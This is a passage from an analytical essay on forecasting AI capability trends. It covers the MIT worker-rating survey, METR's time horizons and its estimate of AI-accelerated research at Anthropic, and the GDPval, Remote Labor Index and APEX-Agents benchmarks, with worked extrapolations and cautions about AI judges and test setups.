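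The MIT survey can't show how much each input contributed, because all the inputs grew over the same 15 months. Run-time spending is especially easy to overlook because the models answered on their default settings. A developer that raised the default amount of reasoning could have raised its models' success rate without training a better model.

Reasoning models also arrived during the survey period, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability, judging each by how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, two separate straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

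If some of the rise from 60% to 71% in the MIT data came from such a jump, the fitted trend overstates the lasting pace. If the jump made up a third of the gain, the lasting pace would be about 0.27 a year instead of 0.411, and the date for 90% success on a 90-minute task would move from September 2028 to April 2030. Six quarters of data are too few to rule this out.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

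Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound mainly because scaling is getting expensive, and they think the cost may become prohibitive. The compute behind frontier models has already grown by several orders of magnitude. Physical limits on chips would raise the cost of further growth. If chips deliver a third more computation per dollar each year, a developer has to spend 2.25 times as much to triple its training compute over a year, or three times as much if chips stop improving.

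So far, customers have been paying for much of the growth. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. This is evidence against an immediate shortage of money for compute. But the eightfold rate can't last long, because three more years of it would multiply revenue by 512.

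Mertens and colleagues also cite signs that algorithmic progress is slowing, from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a somewhat different lesson from the same work, which is that past improvements in algorithms have mostly helped at large scale. It illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training compute *T*:

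*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

With *A* at 100 and *T* at 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling *T* to 20 then raises capability to 400. If real progress resembles this, a slowdown in compute would also hold back the gains from algorithms, and forecasters shouldn't treat the two as independent. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large scale because compute was growing. In that case, they might find different ones if it stopped growing.

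Another argument for a slowdown is that the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning are temporary. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total training compute triples every year. It can increase its reinforcement learning compute tenfold a year for three years, which raises the share to about 3%, 11% and then 37%. A fourth tenfold increase would require more than its total training compute. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total.

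Some forecasters therefore expected METR's doubling time to return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months. The argument could still be right about reinforcement learning, since another source of progress may have replaced its gains as they began to run out.

### AI's growing part in AI research

AI itself is the most likely source of faster progress. If models help researchers find better algorithms, progress can speed up even while compute grows at the same rate as before.

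The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

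METR based the public part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

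A one-off improvement could also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in pace afterward, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fit quite well. The distinction matters for long forecasts because a jump worth six months of progress brings every later date forward by six months, while a doubled pace halves the remaining wait.

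METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers can't check that 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. I would treat the speed-up on benchmarks as fairly well supported and AI's share of it as an informed guess.

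#### How much help a doubling takes

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what METR's estimate would mean for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, on a log scale. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra's estimate is that algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

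2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor. Getting two to three times the output from the same experiments therefore takes four to nine times the labor.

3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

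Cotra worries that this could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. But it might not, because in the same calculation a tenfold gain in labor only doubles the pace, and AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Whether progress compounds depends largely on whether AI's help grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Output per engineer doesn't settle whether the past pace can continue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but discoveries need not increase in proportion to code. METR found no bottleneck in compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,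 2026) reports that METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

#### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind gave a different account in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt reported that month that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

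On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster launches (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

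Both statements may be true. AI could be doing a lot of useful research while overall progress stays on trend, because each improvement now takes more work than the last. Progress may also have sped up between the report and the interview, but the interview provides no measurement of this. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but the models made different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is a poor measure of how fast the best one improved. For now, the October report is the better evidence about Google.

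### Is the MIT projection an upper bound?

A projection that assumes constant progress is an upper bound only if progress can't speed up. METR's assessment suggests that progress has sped up, at least at one company. The survey data could not show the speedup, because the newest models in the survey came out in August 2025 and METR dates the faster pace from October.

But the speed-up may not apply to the MIT tasks. METR's evidence comes mostly from well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR warns that messier work might not have sped up as much. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its results, which come mainly from programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on its fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems where models get five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test,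 and they may not have focused it on tasks like writing shift rosters or lesson plans.

The right multiplier for the MIT forecast is therefore uncertain. If workers' ratings improved in line with Anthropic's benchmark scores, the pace would be 1.9 times the old one, or about 0.78 in log-odds a year. But the MIT survey counts the best models from every developer, so METR's figure of 1.4 may be a better guide. That would give 0.58 a year and bring the date for 90% forward to around November 2027.

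"Constant-pace projection" would be a more accurate label than "upper bound" because it describes the assumption without implying that any error must be in one direction.

### Halving and doubling the pace

Varying the yearly gain is a simple way to include this uncertainty. The table starts from the MIT equation's 71% success rate on 90-minute tasks in mid-August 2025 and changes only the pace after that.

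| Yearly gain in log-odds | Success rate, December 2026 | Passes 80% | Passes 90% | Passes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.206 (half) | 77% | December 2027 | November 2031 | July 2035 |
| 0.411 (as fitted) | 81% | October 2026 | September 2028 | July 2030 |
| 0.822 (double) | 88% | March 2026 | March 2027 | February 2028 |

To get from 71% to 90%, the log-odds must rise by 1.28. Dividing that by the yearly gain gives a wait of 3.1 years at the past pace, 6.2 years at half that pace and 1.6 years at double. A forecaster who thinks a halving and a doubling are equally likely should therefore give a range that extends further after the 3.1-year estimate than before it, because halving the pace adds about three years and doubling it saves only about a year and a half.

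The timing of a change in pace also matters. If the old trend held until December 2026 and the pace then halved, models would pass 90% around July 2030. If the pace doubled instead, they would pass 90% around November 2027. This range is much narrower than the one in the table because models would already have covered more than a third of the distance to 90% by December 2026.

New worker ratings of several current models could probably distinguish the doubled pace from the other two. Telling 77% from 81% would be harder because the trend is uncertain by a few points.

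### Stating the forecast in terms of inputs

Forecasters can also estimate how much the inputs must grow, then derive the date from how fast they are growing. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grew tenfold a year during the survey, with training compute and better algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.2 a year.

Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.411 to the log-odds, or

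gain in log-odds = 0.411 × log10(growth in effective compute).

Going from 71% to 90% then takes 3.1 tenfold increases, which means about 1,300 times the effective compute of August 2025. The date depends on how quickly developers get there:

| What happens after August 2025 | Growth in effective compute per year | Passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms continue as before | 10-fold | September 2028 |
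| Compute grows half as fast on a log scale; algorithms continue | 5.6-fold | October 2029 |
| Compute stops growing; algorithms continue | 3.2-fold | November 2031 |
| Compute continues; algorithms improve three times as fast on a log scale | 100-fold | March 2027 |

The last two rows give the same dates as halving and doubling the pace, but they also show what would have to happen for the pace to change that much. The third row applies if money or chips run short, and the fourth if AI transforms AI research. If compute stopped growing entirely, the third row would probably be too optimistic, because algorithms might then improve more slowly as well.

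A conditional forecast could read: "If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, workers will accept 90% of frontier models' answers to 90-minute tasks by late 2028. If training compute stops growing, this will not happen before late 2031." The forecast should also limit the cost of each answer, because a developer could otherwise reach 90% by spending more at run time than any employer would pay.

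The least certain step is converting compute to success rates. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models, and over a period as short as the survey's, a regression can't reliably separate the effect of compute from that of release date. The survey's smaller open models may help, because their developers often disclose enough to estimate training compute. Comparing models of different sizes released at about the same time would show how much workers' ratings rise with extra compute when algorithms are roughly equal. Until somebody does this, a forecaster should vary the assumed conversion as well as the assumed growth of the inputs.

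## Forecasting from finished work products and freelance projects

The MIT survey scores short text answers, and METR's tasks are mostly software. Two other benchmarks compare finished work by AI models, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an animated video, with what a professional made for the same request. In February 2026, the best model did at least as well as the professional 74% of the time on GDPval and 4% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster who looked at only one of these benchmarks could have concluded either that AI had caught up with white-collar experts or that it could do almost none of their work.

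### How GDPval compares models with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenAI's benchmark of the same name. The benchmark covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which take an expert about seven hours each on average.

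Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarizes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. The model gets the client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns an Excel file.

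Other experts in the same occupation then rank the model's product against the human one without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6%.

Two equally good experts would each score 50% plus half the tie rate on this measure, because both get credit for a tie. Later results had tie rates of 14% to 21%, which puts parity at about 57% to 60%. Opus 4.1 was therefore around ten points short of parity, a larger gap than a comparison with 50% suggests.

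A product can also lose to an expert's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at work on which GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated nearly half of it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and about 29% bad or catastrophic. They preferred GPT-5's version in the remaining 23%. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so if it lost the other 61%, roughly one in six of all its products was unfit for use. Its success rate could then be 39% or a little over 80%, depending on whether it has to match an expert or only produce something usable.

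The paper also estimates what a win rate is worth in working time. An expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time.

For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for an expert working alone. GPT-5 produces its answer 90 times faster than the expert, but using it reduces the expert's time by only 11%. With the same review time, a 74% win rate would save 46%, and a 100% win rate would save 72%. The formula somewhat understates the time saved, since an expert would often repair a poor draft instead of starting over, but it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the review misses.

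### Schrittwieser's forecast of expert parity

In September 2025, just after the first GDPval results came out, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser wrote an essay extending the trend. He expected AI to match human experts in 2026.

This happened sooner on GDPval. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2, dated December 11, 2025, won 50% of its comparisons with experts, tied 21% and lost 29% at its highest reasoning setting. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, for a total of 74%, and lost 26%.

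This forecast was good but not very risky. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly, with win rates rising from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 39% for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is about 21 percentage points a year, and the best model was only about ten points short of parity. Almost any continued improvement would have closed that gap, so the result does little to support one curve over another.

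A harder test is to extend the two OpenAI scores, 12.5% and 39%, to the date of GPT-5.2. A straight line gives 46% and an S-curve gives 49%. The paper defines the win rate as the share of outright wins, and GPT-5.2 won 50% outright, so on that definition both predictions were close. But if the two earlier scores include ties, as the headline scores do, the comparable figure for GPT-5.2 is 71% and both predictions were much too low. Extending a GDPval trend therefore requires scores that all treat ties the same way.

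Parity on the pooled score also doesn't mean parity in every occupation. When GDPval launched, all the models had low win rates in some occupations, while the strongest were near parity in others. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its next generation, GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

### Why the Remote Labor Index started so low

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index on October 28, 2025. In the launch paper, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects to a professional standard.

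The 240 projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* are real jobs that freelancers had already done for clients on Upwork. The paper gives their total value as $143,991. They span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to about 29 hours.

In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone and delivered as a 3D model and realistic images in two kinds of gold. In another, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only one file, the voiceover.

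Three evaluators compare the agent's files for each project with the freelancer's. They judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but high agreement was easy to reach when almost every project failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreeing on good work is harder, and it matters more now that scores are higher.

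The kind of work explains more of the gap than the definition of success does, since both benchmarks require work at least as good as a professional's. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and produce documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, which favors multimedia. Even at the index's launch, the agents' few successes included report writing and data retrieval, along with audio work and image generation.

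Multimedia projects also require agents to operate specialized software, which they did badly. These projects can fail in more ways too, and a client can't use an unfinished video, whereas an expert might still prefer a memo with a weak paragraph. Of the failed projects Scale Labs analyzed, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files (some had more than one problem). In others, a house's design changed from one view to the next.

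Within the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones, so project length does not seem to explain their poor results, even though the projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average.

### Forecasting from two scores

The best automation rate rose slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
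|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

(The last column is the whole number of projects that matches each rate.)

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, which Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* on July 6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had scored only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The later figure of 15.8% matches a count over all 240 projects.

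Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 wanted to know when the rate would reach 50%, and had only the launch score and Fable 5's score, which are about eight months apart.

1. On an exponential, the rate multiplied by 6.3, so it doubled every three months. Going from 15.8% to 50% takes another 1.7 doublings, or about five months.

2. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rose from −3.66 to −1.67, or 0.25 a month. They have to rise by another 1.67 to reach zero, which takes nearly seven months.

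3. On a straight line, the rate rose by about 1.65 percentage points a month. The remaining 34 points take almost 21 months.

Counting from July 1, 2026, the three curves give these forecasts:

| | Exponential | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on November 9, 2026 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Passes 50% | December 2026 | January 2027 | March 2028 |
| Passes 90% | February 2027 | October 2027 | April 2030 |
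| Reaches 100% | March 2027 | Never | October 2030 |

The straight line and the S-curve diverge immediately here, unlike in the MIT data, because the rate starts near zero. In that range, a constant gain in log-odds produces growing gains in percentage points, and an S-curve is nearly the same as an exponential.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3%. The exponential had predicted this score almost exactly, the S-curve was six points too low, and the straight line was off by 18 points.

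Continuing to use the exponential would be a mistake because it passes 100% in March 2027. Hinchcliffe also warns that the three-month doubling describes past scores, and that the score has a maximum. The November result doesn't clearly favor the exponential over the S-curve either. If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 runs from about 35% to 48%, and the S-curve's prediction is right at the lower end.

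The comparison also depends on a single model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 had come out a month later, the best of these scores would have been slightly below the straight line, and the exponential would have looked badly wrong. Record scores can stay flat for months and then jump, so a check on a single day is a poor way to choose a curve.

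The launch score is also uncertain because it represents only six projects. Its confidence interval, of the same kind, runs from 1.2% to 5.3%. Starting the S-curve from those two values instead moves the date it reaches 50% from late January 2027 to late November 2026 or early June 2027.

With the new score, the date for 50% depends much less on which curve is used. An S-curve through the launch score and Fable 5.2's score reaches 50% in mid-December 2026, and a straight line through the July and November scores reaches it later that month. The S-curve reaches 90% in August 2027 and the straight line in July. The actual date for 50% will depend on when a company releases a good enough model, which neither curve can predict to within a few weeks.

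The log-odds on the Remote Labor Index have risen by about 3.2 a year since launch. At that pace, the score would take about 16 months to rise from February's 4% to 74%, the score on GDPval. That is a long time for someone planning next year's staffing, but much shorter than the gap between the two scores would suggest.

The dates for 90% are less certain because nobody has shown that the ceiling is 100%. If a second freelancer redid each project, evaluators would presumably prefer the original fairly often. Without that comparison, it is hard to know what automation rate would put AI on par with a professional, or how much of the remaining gap to 100% reflects differences in taste.

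### Better models and better elicitation

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of an existing model. It depends on things like the prompt, the spending limit and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use files and tools. The Remote Labor Index improved all three between October 2025 and July 2026, so part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from changes to the test setup.

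At launch, the limit was $30 per project. Brand and Burnham report that agents also had only one hour and computers with little of the relevant software. The organizers extended the time and added software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, but the model still scored only about 4%. This suggests that the original limits were not the main reason for the low scores.

The July setup was much more generous. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI, which are tools for software developers, and could also click and type in graphical programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

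The organizers also added a worker-critic loop, in which one agent does the project and a second reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files and checking them against the brief. The first agent revises the work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. The loop seems well suited to catching missing or corrupt files, which were common among the early failures.

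No scores were published for the launch agents in the July setup, so we can't separate the effect of the setup from the effect of better models. The three July models shared most of that setup, so the scaffold doesn't explain why Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, although Fable 5's larger budget might have helped.

Suppose the new setup would have doubled the launch score to 5%. An S-curve from 5% to 15.8% reaches 50% in May 2027 instead of January, and predicts 27% for November 9. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would then mean either that models had improved faster after July than before, or that the setup had improved again. Anthropic gives the details of its evaluations in the model's system card, where a forecaster should check that the budget, scaffold and judges match July's before putting both scores on the same trend line.

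GDPval scores also depend on how the model is prompted and run. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them. They also let it fetch web pages and had it produce four versions of each product, from which another copy of GPT-5 picked the best. The prompting raised the same model's win rate by five percentage points, which equals nearly three months of progress at 21 points a year.

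The higher scores are still valid. Employers will use whatever scaffold works best, so a forecast of what AI can do should include these gains. But removing a one-hour time limit helps only once, and a forecaster who extends the whole rise assumes that equally large setup improvements will keep coming. Running one old model in each new setup would show how much of the rise came from the setup and should be subtracted before extending the trend.

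### What happens when AI does the scoring

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Remote Labor Index tried to automate it. Its automated judge is a frontier agent that inspects both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The pass threshold was set so that the judge's average matched the human scores for four earlier agents, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%.

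The judge overestimated the rates of newer models. Its rate for GPT-5.5 was 17.9%, about 2.9 times the human evaluators' 6.25%, and its rate for Opus 4.8 was 18.8%, about 2.3 times their 8.33%. However, it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

A floor-plan project shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model without textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. An AI judge that is bad at operating 3D software may see only the picture and miss the problem, which is obvious to an evaluator who opens the 3D file.

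An error like this distorts a trend more than it distorts a single comparison. The judge's scores were right for the older models but too high for the newer ones, which makes progress look faster than it was. If the judge had passed three times too many projects for every model, the doubling time would have been unaffected.

The effect on a forecast is large. In the interval between the earlier agents and Opus 4.8, the human scores rose by 0.98 in log-odds and the judge's by about 2.0. Extrapolating the human scores along an S-curve gives 50% about 2.4 such intervals after Opus 4.8, while extrapolating the judge's scores gives 50% after only 0.7 intervals, less than a third of the wait.

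OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between two experts. A grader can agree that often and still slightly favor newer models, and over several generations that bias becomes part of the trend. Similarly, the AI judges that Lyu and Thompson used to assess the MIT survey answers were better at ranking answers than at estimating how many were acceptable.

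AI judges are still useful for ranking models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval in which Gemini 3 Pro compares models' work products with each other. Since this version includes no human work, it can show which model is ahead but not whether either has reached parity with humans. Forecasting the automation rate itself requires people to score at least a sample of each new model's work, and the forecaster should leave out scores from a judge that nobody has checked on models of the same generation.

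### What self-contained tasks leave out

In their review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham compared both benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law take an expert about two hours on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%.

APEX-Agents is messier than GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which supply only the files a task needs. In one APEX-Agents task, an agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. It has to find the relevant documents among files about another client and about privacy laws outside Europe.

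This may partly explain why the APEX-Agents score was so far below GDPval's, even though the tasks are shorter. But Mercor, the company that developed APEX-Agents, also used language models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffold held the models back too, because it makes them manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage common Python software the models could have used directly. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how much of a banker's or lawyer's work AI could do.

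APEX-Agents is messy, but it has the same basic format as the other benchmarks. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and submits once. Most office work involves some back-and-forth with a client or manager, first to find out what they want and again after they see a draft. The work also has to fit the company's policies and other projects. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI can automate a profession from end to end. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents.

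An experiment in the GDPval paper supports them. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The argument concerns what the benchmarks can show, not whether models can handle the rest of the job. A model that could complete every freelance project might also be good at questioning a client. The argument applies less strongly to the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often start from a short brief and a folder of files. But the index excludes work that requires direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service.

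A more direct approach is to test models on an organization's real work, as Epoch AI did with its own in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to gather context and use the same tools as Epoch's staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric.

That 65% isn't comparable to an automation rate, because a rubric gives partial credit. A model could earn two-thirds of the points on every task without producing anything a manager would accept. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks are a small sample from one research group, but they include some of the work that larger benchmarks leave out. Fable 5.2 fell short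 on them in the same month that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

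## Checking whether a trend carries over to another field of work

A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will be able to handle insurance claims or tax advice will rarely find a benchmark for that work, and has to borrow numbers from another field. Three numbers matter, and any of them may fail to carry over even if the others do.

1. The level is the success rate of today's models. To test it, ask people in the new field to score the models on typical tasks, using the same quality threshold as the original study. A hundred tasks give a margin of about ten percentage points either way, which is enough to tell 60% from 40% but not from 55%.

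2. The success-duration slope is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Testing it requires tasks of very different lengths, ideally from minutes to days, with times from people who have actually done them. The forecaster should fit each model separately.

3. The rate is how much success improves per year on the same tasks. To test it, run an old model and a new one with the same setup and the same judges. At the MIT survey's pace, a year takes a 60% success rate to 69%, and detecting a difference that small takes a few hundred tasks.

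The level is the easiest to check, but the forecast date depends mostly on the rate. If only the level differs, the new field follows the old one with a fixed delay, equal to the gap in log-odds divided by the yearly gain in log-odds. If the rate also differs, the delay grows or shrinks over time.

### How steeply success falls with task length

Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 in their survey and estimated −1.08 from METR's software data. These have very different effects on a model that succeeds 60% of the time:

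| | Slope | Task 10 times as long | Task 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | −0.27 | 53% | 47% |
| METR software tasks, as estimated by the MIT group | −1.08 | 34% | 15% |
| METR software tasks, typical single model | −2.0 | 17% | 3% |

The last row comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which puts the average slope for a single model at roughly 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. The MIT group's slope is probably shallower because it pools models from several years. GPT-2 failed almost everything longer than a few seconds and recent models pass most tasks under an hour, so a curve through all of them falls more gently than the curve for any single model. The steeper slope also fits better with METR's other results. A slope of −1.08 would make the 80% time horizon 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon,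 but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter.

Mertens and colleagues tested three explanations for the difference between the two studies. One was that some of METR's tasks take a person only seconds, and models almost always get these right, while O*NET has no tasks that short. But removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99.

Another possible explanation was that workers misjudged how long the tasks take. Mertens and colleagues ruled this out as a full explanation because it would require a typical error of 5.5-fold, but a smaller error might be enough. Treating the reported times as correct and adding random error to them gives a figure close to 5.5, but the reported times already contain the workers' errors. A tenth of the reported times are half an hour or less, and a tenth are 25 hours or more. Given this spread, if three-quarters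 of the variance in the logarithm of the reported times were error, the slope would shrink to a quarter of its true value, and the typical error would be about 2.4-fold.

Two people could easily disagree that much about how long a report takes. But with errors that large, the true times would span only a sevenfold range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. That seems too narrow for a sample that includes both splitting a restaurant bill and designing a nine-month leadership program. Errors in the times probably explain more of the gap than the 5.5 figure suggests, though not all of it.

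The third explanation was that pooling 41 models could hide steep curves for individual ones. When Mertens and colleagues fit each model separately, the curves were mostly no steeper than the pooled one. Pooling seems instead to have flattened the curve estimated from METR's data, so the real difference between the studies is larger than the one Mertens and colleagues set out to explain.

Mertens and colleagues favor a fourth explanation, which is that METR and the survey used different kinds of tasks. Most of METR's tasks have a definite answer, such as finding a subtle bug, and one mistake can ruin hours of work. The survey's tasks are open-ended, and a lesson plan with one weak activity may still be usable.

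METR's results on video support a related explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects the drop is small because a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video. The same may apply to the MIT survey, which used short prompts and a 700-word limit. A forecaster should therefore be careful about applying the survey's flat slope to long office projects in which the model has to do all the intermediate work.

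### When a time horizon is the wrong measure

A time horizon is useful only where longer tasks are harder for models. In its 2025 study, METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length, which is 0.83 per tenfold increase. The MIT survey's slope is a third of that. Even its steepest occupational group, personal care and service, has a slope of −0.39 per tenfold increase. By METR's rule, the MIT data are unsuitable for calculating a time horizon, and the survey's 2.7-month doubling time should not appear in the same table as METR's.

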